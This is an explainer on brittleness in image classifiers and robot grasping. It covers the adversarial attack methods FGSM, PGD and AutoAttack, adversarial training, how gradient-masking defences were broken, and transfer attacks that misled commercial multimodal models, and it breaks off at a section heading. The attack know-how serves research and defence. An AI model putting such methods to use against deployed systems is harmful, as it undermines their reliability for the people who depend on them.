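# Brittleness of robot grasping and image classification under small changes to the input

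## What a small change to the input is, and when it counts as a failure

Brittleness is the tendency of a system that does well on its usual tests to fail when its input changes slightly. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and more recently in robots that pick up objects. A brittle classifier might label a photograph "dog" and a nearly identical copy "ship", and a brittle robot might lift one bottle reliably but drop another whose neck is a few millimetres wider. The wider neck may make the second bottle harder to hold, whereas the change to the photograph doesn't make the dog harder for a person to recognise. The two failures still look similar, and robotics papers often describe theirs in terms borrowed from the work on images.

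### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. Each pixel in a grey picture has one brightness value, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and each pixel in a colour picture has three values. The images in CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection with ten categories, are 32 pixels square, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other standard collection, has larger photographs and 1,000 categories.

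A classifier turns those numbers into one score per category and picks the category with the highest score. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works through a toy picture of four pixels with brightnesses 56, 231, 24 and 2. The toy classifier has one weight per pixel for each category, plus a constant. For "dog" the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The classifier picks "dog" because the same calculation with other weights and constants gives only −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide's figure of 61.95 omits the constant).

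Real classifiers stack many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the scores fit a large set of labelled images. Testing uses images kept out of training, of which CIFAR-10 has 10,000. Clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

### How researchers measure a small change

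A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, such as a change to an image's pixels, an object's shape or a camera's position. For pixels, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the test allows. The most common budget caps the change to each brightness value separately. At a budget of 4/255, a pixel of brightness 120 may move to anything from 116 to 124, and every other pixel may also change independently by up to the same amount. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares classifiers' accuracy with and without attack, uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

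In the toy picture, a change within the 4/255 budget lowers the dog score most when it reduces each of the first three pixels by 4. The score then drops from 437.9 to 418.3, still far above the others, so no change within the budget alters the answer. There is no calculation this short for a network with millions of weights, so researchers mostly use search programs to look for a harmful change.

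The budget does not reliably reflect how noticeable a change is to people. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one by any of the usual measures, because so many brightness values change sharply at once. Two altered pictures can also be equally far from the original by the same measures and look nothing alike.

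An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives a similar definition. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a wider one that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, such as a spam image drawn from scratch. Most research on image classifiers uses the narrower definition. The distinction matters mainly for security, where real attackers seldom have reason to keep their changes within a set limit.

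Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a set of strong attacks within the budget. *RobustBench* (2020), the standard public ranking, measures it with a fixed group of attack programs named AutoAttack. The attacks look for the most damaging change to each image, and the score averages the results over all images. This score is an upper limit because the attacks can miss harmful changes, so a better attack can lower a classifier's score but never raise it.

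The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on worst-case altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

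where x is a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier, θ its weights and L the size of its error. The inner part looks for the change δ, within the budget, that makes the error largest. The outer part then adjusts the weights to make that largest error small, on average over the training pictures.

### From a camera image to a closed gripper

Many grasping robots use a parallel-jaw gripper, a hand with two flat fingers that close towards each other. A grasp planner is software that chooses where and how the gripper takes hold. *Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes one such planner. A camera looks at a single object on a table and produces a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a brightness. The planner uses pairs of opposite points on the object's surface to generate several hundred possible grasps, each with a position, an angle and a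 height. For each grasp, a neural network takes a patch of the depth image, 32 pixels square and rotated to line up with the fingers, and estimates the probability that the grasp will succeed. The robot carries out the grasp with the highest estimated probability.

Newer planners follow the same basic procedure. *2D and 3D Grasp Planners for the GET Asymmetrical Gripper* (2026) adapts it to a hand with V-shaped jaws and three points of contact, and the arm still executes the highest-rated candidate.

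Once the fingers close, the object stays put or slips depending on its weight, its surface and exactly where the fingers touch it. The camera measures neither weight nor friction. A small change can therefore corrupt the depth image and lead the planner to choose a bad grasp, or it can make the object slip even though the planner chose a sensible one.

Other robots have no separate planning step. They run a policy, a program (usually a trained network) that repeatedly turns what the robot senses into movements until the attempt ends. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Because each movement changes the next camera image, a policy can correct an early error or make it worse.

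A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, real or simulated, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the task. The success rate depends heavily on the rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that 90% with retries is a different result from 90% at the first attempt, and that a task with several stages can have a low overall success rate even if each stage looks good. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Time limits also matter, so Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, records how long each operation takes and separates hard failures, such as an item lost outside the work area, from attempts that were unfinished when time ran out.

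The fairest human comparison is teleoperation, in which a person controls the same robot remotely. The person must use the same clumsy robot fingers as the software, usually without a sense of touch. Operators vary widely in skill, as the trials in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) show, so a baseline from one operator is weak.

### Three claims about brittleness

People who call a system brittle may mean that it fails under a worst-case change found by search, under ordinary variation such as evening light or a camera knocked a few centimetres to the side, or under a physical change to the object. Evidence for any one of these kinds of brittleness is weak evidence for the other two.

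Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish ordinary changes from searched ones. For ordinary changes, they measure how often the classifier is right on average, over many pictures and a list of everyday corruptions such as fog and blur. For searched changes, which are tailored to the classifier, the measure is the worst result over all small changes. Suppose a picture has a million allowed alterations and exactly one of them flips the label. A perfect search would find that one and record a failure, while an average over the million would show almost complete success, and both results would correctly describe the same classifier.

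Ordinary variation is usually a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. These shifts can happen without anyone intending them. For example, when a robot trained in a laboratory is installed in a warehouse, its input differs from the training data in several ways from the start.

For physical changes, *Adversarial Grasp Objects* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial grasp object as one that is physically similar to a given object but significantly less graspable for a specified grasping policy. An object can meet this definition because the policy chooses a bad grasp when good ones exist, or because the object has no good grasps.

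Experiments often combine the claims. Vassilev and colleagues list the case of printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition, which are physical objects with a pattern found by search. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) also search, but over the shapes of objects. They bend a digital model and run the robot's policy on each version in simulation. For any experiment, it helps to ask separately how the change was chosen and what was changed.

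### A fooled system or a harder task

Changing the pixels in a stored photograph of a dog doesn't change what was photographed, so the correct label is still "dog" and a classifier that gives another answer is wrong. But changing a physical object can change what a robot has to do to grasp it, and can make the grasp impossible. For example, a steep, smooth cone will slip out from between two flat fingers whatever software controls them.

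*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes by whether they alter the images, the movements an expert would need to make, or both. New lighting or a new camera angle is purely visual because the required movements stay the same. A change in friction or weight is purely behavioural because it alters the required movements but not the images. A new object shape or position alters both. Purely visual changes are the closest robotic counterpart to altered pixels, and a failure after one is fairly direct evidence of a fault in the software.

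The test does not quite settle the matter for shape, because a changed task is not always a harder one. A mug turned round needs another approach but may be just as easy to lift. The task has become harder only if the best remaining grasp is less secure than the best grasp before. Some experiments make the task harder on purpose. In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) start from a given grasp and deform the object so that gravity twists it more strongly in the fingers and the hold resists disturbance less well. They also stress that lowering a network's score for a grasp does not mean the physical grasp will fail, and a grasp with a high score can still slip.

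A failed grasp on an altered object needs a control before it can be blamed on the software. One control is to have a person attempt the same task by teleoperating the same robot. *Fiatlux* (2026), a test in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, uses teleoperation to check that each part of the task can be done at all. Because a hard object slows a person as well as a policy, Arkhangelskiy divides the human time by the policy's time separately for each object. Another control, used by Goel and colleagues, is to train the failing policy further on the altered object and test it again. If it then succeeds, the gripper was capable of the task.

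These controls can show that a task was possible, but not that it was impossible, because a failure may only mean that the operator was unskilled or the retraining was too short. Success after retraining on the same object also doesn't show that any competent system would find the task easy, so a policy that recovers this way wasn't necessarily incompetent before.

Image classification has a milder form of the same problem, because a large enough budget can change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual budget of 8/255 and found that some no longer fitted their original labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes changes made specifically to alter what a picture shows, with 40 people as judges and budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 of the brightness range. The smaller of these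 is about nineteen times 4/255. A classifier that keeps the old label on such a picture is wrong but is scored as correct, so pictures also need a human check, though far less often than objects do.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

One altered input is enough to show that a failure exists, provided someone has checked that a correct answer was still possible. It doesn't matter how contrived the search for that input was. Failing to find such an input shows much less, unless a mathematical proof covers every allowed change.

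Estimating how often a system will fail in use requires a test sample that resembles use. Robust accuracy depends on whether an attack can find a slightly altered version of each picture that the classifier gets wrong, and a camera may never produce that version. Tests with ordinary corruptions come closer, but their results depend on which corruptions the designers chose and how severe they made them. Researchers can run thousands of robot rollouts in simulation, but these measure failures in a simulated world, and real robots supply far fewer rollouts. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts, its success rate is 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

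To establish the cause of a failure, an experiment has to change one thing and hold the rest constant. Gao and colleagues call such a change an atomic perturbation. If a trial both moves the camera and swaps the object, either change could explain a failure. Theories of brittleness help by predicting which changes should harm performance and which should not. Experiments on people show whether a change that makes a classifier fail also makes the image hard for people to recognize.

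The consequences of a failure in use are the hardest to measure in a laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as depending on how exposed a system is to an event and how severe the outcome would be, and a test score measures neither. Gilmer and colleagues note that a self-driving car must cope with a stop sign that has blown over or was never put up, so misreading a sign need not lead to a crash. Records from everyday use can show the consequences of failures, including retries and calls for human help, but they seldom include a control, so they are weak evidence about causes.

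## Searching for the smallest change that fools an image classifier

By 2013 neural networks had become the best programs for labelling photographs, and researchers generally took it for granted that a network that recognised a photograph would also recognise a near-copy of it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption by looking for near-copies that broke it. They took a picture x, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

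$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here m is the number of brightness values in the picture, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white, and the last condition keeps every altered value inside that range. The size of the change, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Solving this exactly is too hard for a real network, so they minimised a sum instead:

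$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

The second term gets smaller as the network's answer gets closer to the wrong label, and c sets the penalty for a larger change. They used a standard optimisation program to adjust all the brightness values together, and repeated the run with different values of c to find a small change that produced the wrong label.

The search succeeded on every network and picture tested. It made AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classify all of the randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich". The average change over 64 photographs was about 0.0065 of the brightness range, or less than two of the 255 steps.

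In tests on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, random noise caused far fewer errors than these changes. Changes averaging 0.058 made one small network mislabel every picture in its training set. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the pictures.

Changes made for one network sometimes fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes made for a somewhat larger digit network fooled the small one on 20.3% of pictures, while changes made for the small network fooled the larger one on only 6.6%. Some changes even carried over between networks trained on separate sets of pictures. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and an attacker may not need access to the target network.

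### One step instead of a long search

The 2013 search was slow because it solved a separate optimisation problem for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

J is the network's error on picture x with correct label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The method has three steps:

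1. Run the picture through the network and compute the error.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient ∇ₓJ, which has one entry per brightness value and gives the rate at which the error rises as that value rises. Training uses almost the same calculation, except that it asks about the weights instead of the pixels.
3. Discard the size of each entry and keep its sign. Raise the brightness by ε where the sign is positive and lower it by ε where the sign is negative.

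The method changes every value that has a non-zero gradient by the full budget, because the budget limits each value separately and changing one value less would not allow another to change more. If the aim is only to lower the dog score of the four-pixel picture described earlier, the method subtracts 4 from each of the first three pixels, as before.

For a classifier that simple, the recipe finds the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 of the brightness range. The digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily after a change of that size. For a deep network the recipe is only an approximation, because it treats the error as rising in a straight line across the whole budget. Even so, at the same budget, a much stronger digit classifier mislabelled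 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have filtered out the mistakes.

The paper's best-known example pairs a picture of a panda with an altered copy that looks identical to a person. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to figures repeated in *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The change to each pixel value was limited to 0.007 on the network's internal scale, equivalent to one brightness step in an 8-bit image file.

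### Many small steps

One step is a crude search, because the gradient describes the error only in the immediate neighbourhood of the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

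where L is again the error, α is the step size, S is the set of changes the budget allows, and Π moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its nearest edge. The search begins at a random point inside the budget.

Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and each step changes it by 2, two steps with a positive gradient take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection moves it back to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, so the sign of this pixel's gradient may have reversed. If so, the next step lowers it to 126, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

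Such a search could get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though a much more damaging change exists within the allowed limit. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but for any one picture nearly all of them reached about the same error, with no outliers. They conjectured that any attack using only gradients would do little better than PGD, though they accepted that there might be a few isolated, more damaging points that gradients wouldn't lead to.

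### Training against the attack

A developer can run an attack during training if it takes little enough compute. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the one-step method, weighting each original digit and its altered copy equally. The error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, as a control, the error rate stayed at 86% to 90%.

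The protection was narrow. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with larger budgets, the networks had no resistance to PGD, because they had overfitted to the small set of changes that the one-step method produces.

They treated training as the min-max problem set out earlier, with the attacker's search nested inside the developer's adjustment of the weights. The goal is to make the largest error that any allowed change can cause small, because then no allowed change to the picture can fool the network, whatever attack anyone invents later. In practice, the training loop runs PGD on each picture in a batch using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered copies. It then repeats the process with new attacks, because the old ones were computed for the previous weights. With seven PGD steps per picture, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments,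 each adjustment takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem justifies using the altered pictures to adjust the weights, but it assumes a smooth error function and an exact solution to the inner problem. Neither assumption holds for these networks, so the case for the method is that the error on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures, so the protection lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. The protection also needed a large network, as very small ones trained against PGD gave every picture the same label.

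### Why so many defences failed

Adversarial training took a lot of computation and left half the pictures vulnerable, so researchers proposed dozens of alternatives. Most of them worked less well than first reported. An early one, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the confidence values of a first, and it reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

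Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave a general explanation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient less useful to an attacker. For example, a defence might round every brightness value to a coarse scale before classifying the picture. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the pictures that fool the classifier still exist.

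An attacker can work around each way of spoiling the gradient. For a step like rounding, the attacker runs the picture forward through the real defence but computes the gradient as if the step were absent, which is accurate enough because the step's output is close to its input. For a defence that randomly shifts or resizes the picture, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For one that runs the picture through a long internal loop, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop. Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to reduce six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the last to 55%, each at the budget its inventors had chosen. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what Mądry and colleagues had reported.

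According to the same paper, a developer should be suspicious if one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, or if random guessing finds harmful changes that a gradient search misses. Another warning sign is if an attack with no limit on the size of the change ever fails, since it can turn the picture into anything.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, in most cases to that of an undefended baseline. The original tests had often reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence, or had the search maximise a quantity that could rise without the label changing. Several papers had also combined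 their defence with adversarial training, and the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone.

They had picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But independent reviewers had accepted all thirteen, and the inventors of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, while those of the other didn't reply. So a robustness figure that comes only from a defence's inventors deserves very little weight.

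### A standard test

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. They traced many of PGD's failures to two of its standard settings.

One problem was the fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

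The other was the usual measure of error, cross-entropy, which depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, every answer stays the same, but its confidence in the top category becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In one published defence this had happened for almost every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. Croce and Hein therefore added a measure that ignores scale:

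$$\text{DLR} = \frac{r-s}{h_1-h_3}$$

Here s is the score of the correct category, r is the highest score among the other categories, and h₁ and h₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The ratio is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive once the predicted label changes to a wrong one. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the ratio.

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD, one for each measure, with two other attacks. One looks for the smallest change that alters the label, much as the 2013 search did. The other tries up to 5,000 modified copies of a picture without using gradients, so it still works where a defence has spoiled the gradient. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to fool, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Across more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack found a lower robust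 accuracy than the paper introducing the classifier had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than ten points.

This is in tension with the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The *RobustBench* ranking is a compromise between the two positions. It admits only classifiers on which standard attacks are known to be reliable, which excludes any that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. Outsiders are also invited to attack the entries by other means, and if they succeed, the ranking lists the lower accuracy. The admission rule also excludes defences that use randomness but are genuinely robust.

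### Where the best models stand in 2026

The most robust classifiers on record still misclassify a large share of attacked pictures. The table lists the top entry for each picture collection beside the best ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* took the top entries from the RobustBench records in July 2026. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Collection and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary classifier |
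|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AutoAttack causes the top model to misclassify about one in five of the pictures it gets right when they are unaltered. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 66.56% in 2021 and later to 75.28%. The true gain is probably a little larger, because the 2017 figure comes from a weaker attack. All three top entries are adversarially trained networks with a processing step added after training.

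The last column exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust, because the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs and often more training data. It is fairer to compare each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design. On ImageNet, where *VanillaBench* found an exact match for all 30 robust models, the average loss is 8.5 points of clean accuracy, with a range from 20.5 points lost to 0.4 gained. On CIFAR-10 the average loss is 7.6 points, but more than half of those models were matched only to a similar design, so that figure is less reliable. A robust model is a poor choice for a system that nobody is attacking, because it makes roughly eight more mistakes in every hundred ordinary pictures and provides protection the system doesn't need.

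Progress also seems to have slowed. The newest model in the RobustBench records that *VanillaBench* used dates from 2024. That year, Bartoldson and colleagues forecast how far adversarial training could go by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount of training data, and extending them to larger computing budgets. McDonald, Lei and colleagues, including Bartoldson, summarize the result in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) as a warning that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient and that the field needs another approach. A score of 100% is the wrong target at 8/255 because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels, as the 2024 study found with human judges.

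The two years since then are consistent with the forecast, but they are weak evidence for it. The ranking may have no new entries because researchers have reached a limit, or because they have stopped using large amounts of computation on pictures 32 pixels wide.

### Multimodal models and longer reasoning

Much of the attention has moved to multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words. These models train on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, but small changes to a picture can still fool them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available networks to make slightly altered pictures, which then misled leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

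Researchers also hoped that a model would resist attacks better if it reasoned longer before answering. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025, as McDonald and colleagues describe. Longer reasoning made many text attacks on OpenAI's o1 model much less successful, but the success rate of altered images fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only when the part of the model that processes the picture is already fairly robust. If that part misidentifies what the picture shows, the model reasons from a false description. They tested several models on the same 200 photographs, which had been altered at a budget of 16/255 to fool other commercial systems. Each model chose one of 30 labels for each photograph, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

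| Model | Altered pictures, direct answer | Altered pictures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, no adversarial training | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, light adversarial training | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, heavy adversarial training | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The gain was statistically significant, at the strict 1% level they had set, only for the two models with adversarial training. On its own, that is weak support for their idea, because all three models improved and, with 200 pictures, a gain of 6.5 points is hard to distinguish from one of 9.5. Adversarial training made a much bigger difference than reasoning did, and greater size did not make up for its absence. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a far larger model, fell from 57% on the original photographs to 13% on the altered ones when it had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and reasoning raised that only to 18%.

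A second experiment is more persuasive because it attacked the tested model directly. McDonald and colleagues ran PGD with full access to each model's weights, trying to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture, such as "cube" for a football. As a crude form of extra computation, they added a sentence with the correct description to the prompt and repeated it up to five times. At a very large budget of 64/255, this raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the heavily trained model from 25 to 63, compared with a rise from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no adversarial training. The gap is wide, although the averages cover only four pictures with three questions each.

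The change that fooled the unprotected model looked like faint noise over an intact ball, whereas PGD fooled the heavily trained model only by making the ball look like a cube. In that case, it is doubtful whether "cube" is a mistake. Experiments with human subjects address the separate question of whether such models process pictures as people do.

The same pattern appeared in InternVL 3.5, a model built to reason at length. Thousands of extra words of reasoning per picture brought significant gains only after the researchers gave its vision component some adversarial training. Given an altered photograph of a weevil, the retrained version mentioned the insect's long snout 28 times and identified the insect correctly, while the original version stated that there was no snout. Extra computation at answer time therefore looks useful alongside adversarial training but weak as a replacement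 for it.

### Altered pictures seen through a camera

All these attacks feed exact brightness values straight into the classifier. A robot or a car gets its images from a camera, and a slight change in light or angle shifts most brightness values by more than the attack budget. One might therefore reasonably expect the attacks' finely tuned changes to lose their effect.

In an early experiment, researchers printed ImageNet pictures slightly altered to cause errors, photographed the prints with a mobile phone and gave the photographs to Inception, a standard ImageNet classifier. Inception still mislabelled a large fraction of them, even though the researchers had made no special effort to allow for the camera.

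An attacker who does make that effort can use the averaging technique that defeated randomised defences. Instead of maximising the error on one exact picture, the search maximises the average error over many simulated views:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

Here t is a random transformation, such as a small rotation or a change of brightness, drawn from a set T of transformations the camera might introduce. A change to the image that fools the classifier under most of these transformations has a good chance of fooling it when printed and photographed. That chance depends on how closely T matches the real camera and lighting, which only a physical trial can establish.

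These prints show that the weakness isn't confined to image files. But a search produced the patterns and someone has to put the prints in front of the camera, so they don't show that such patterns occur by accident in ordinary scenes. Tests with flat prints of objects also provide little evidence about solid objects whose shape has changed.

### How far a searched failure can be generalised

The noise experiments of 2013 and 2014 are the best indication of how rarely chance would produce these failures. Random noise much stronger than the changes found by search did the digit networks almost no harm. Training on random noise also gave almost no protection against those changes, presumably because the noise so seldom resembled them. A robust accuracy of 62% means that for at least 38% of the test pictures, the classifier misclassifies either the original or some nearly identical copy. It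 doesn't mean that the classifier will misread 38% of the pictures from a warehouse camera, because chance would rarely produce the copies that fool it.

The figure also depends on the attacker knowing every weight. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD changes computed on a separately trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the changes were computed on the network itself. With changes computed on a network of the same design that had no adversarial training, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images. Changes computed on another network work far better against models that have had no adversarial training, which is why the commercial multimodal models were so easy to fool.

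Robustness at one budget also transfers poorly to changes that are larger or measured differently. Athalye and colleagues note that training against attacks that cap the change to each brightness value gives only limited protection when the attacker measures the size of the change differently. On MNIST, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.3 failed abruptly once the budget went slightly above 0.3.

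For a given perturbation budget, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and how close it comes depends on the kind of model. The true value cannot be calculated exactly for networks of useful size, and the mathematical methods that guarantee a minimum often give one far below it. For adversarially trained networks, the upper limit seems to be close. The top CIFAR-10 entry of 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the strongest additional attack recorded in *RobustBench* lowered that by only 0.02 points. For a new type of defence, the published figure can be too high by almost its entire value, as it was for most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

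## Theories of why small changes flip a classifier's answer

Attack programs can find a small change that flips a classifier's answer on almost any picture, but researchers have proposed explanations since 2013 without agreeing on why such changes exist. A good explanation has to fit at least two results from the attack experiments: a change found by search does far more damage than much stronger random noise, and a change made for one network often fools another trained separately. It should also help developers decide whether to work on the data, the size of the network or the training method.

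### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation in 2014, when they introduced the one-step attack. They argued that a neural network, despite its many layers, responds to small changes almost as a weighted sum does, and that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in such a sum.

Take a colour photograph 224 pixels square, a common size for ImageNet classifiers. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 brightness values. Suppose the classifier's preference for "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may move each value by one brightness step, or 1/255 of the range. If every move matches the sign of its weight, the preference shifts by

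$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the signs of the moves are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

The aligned change is about 388 times as effective, though it moves no brightness value any further. A shift of 5.9 is also large in practice. Under the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, a category that leads another by 5.9 is more than 350 times as probable.

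If networks are this close to linear, one step should do about as much damage as many, and networks with a more curved response should be harder to fool. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) cites early support for the second prediction from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had some evidence that networks with non-linear units resist attack better, and from other researchers, whose calculated limits suggest that quadratic classifiers are more robust than linear ones. But PGD, which takes many small steps, clearly beats the one-step attack, and networks trained on one-step attacks remain vulnerable to PGD. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take this as a sign that curvature in the network's response matters even for changes within the allowed size.

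A more basic problem is that the factor of 388 is just the square root of 150,528, so it applies to any weighted sum with equal-sized weights, including a robust one. The effect of a 5.9-point shift depends on the normal gap between cat and dog scores. Suppose typical cat and dog photographs differed by a tenth of the brightness range at every value, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Their scores would be about 150 points apart, and a shift of 5.9 would change almost nothing.

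Researchers have trained linear classifiers to resist attack, in work cited by *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019). In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) say that almost every classifier, even a theoretically optimal one, does worse against a worst-case change than against an average one, so this gap can't be unique to neural networks. The sum explains very well why a change found by search flips the answer more easily than random noise does, but not why training produces weights that respond so weakly to the large differences between photographs and so strongly to tiny ones.

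### Predictive but fragile features

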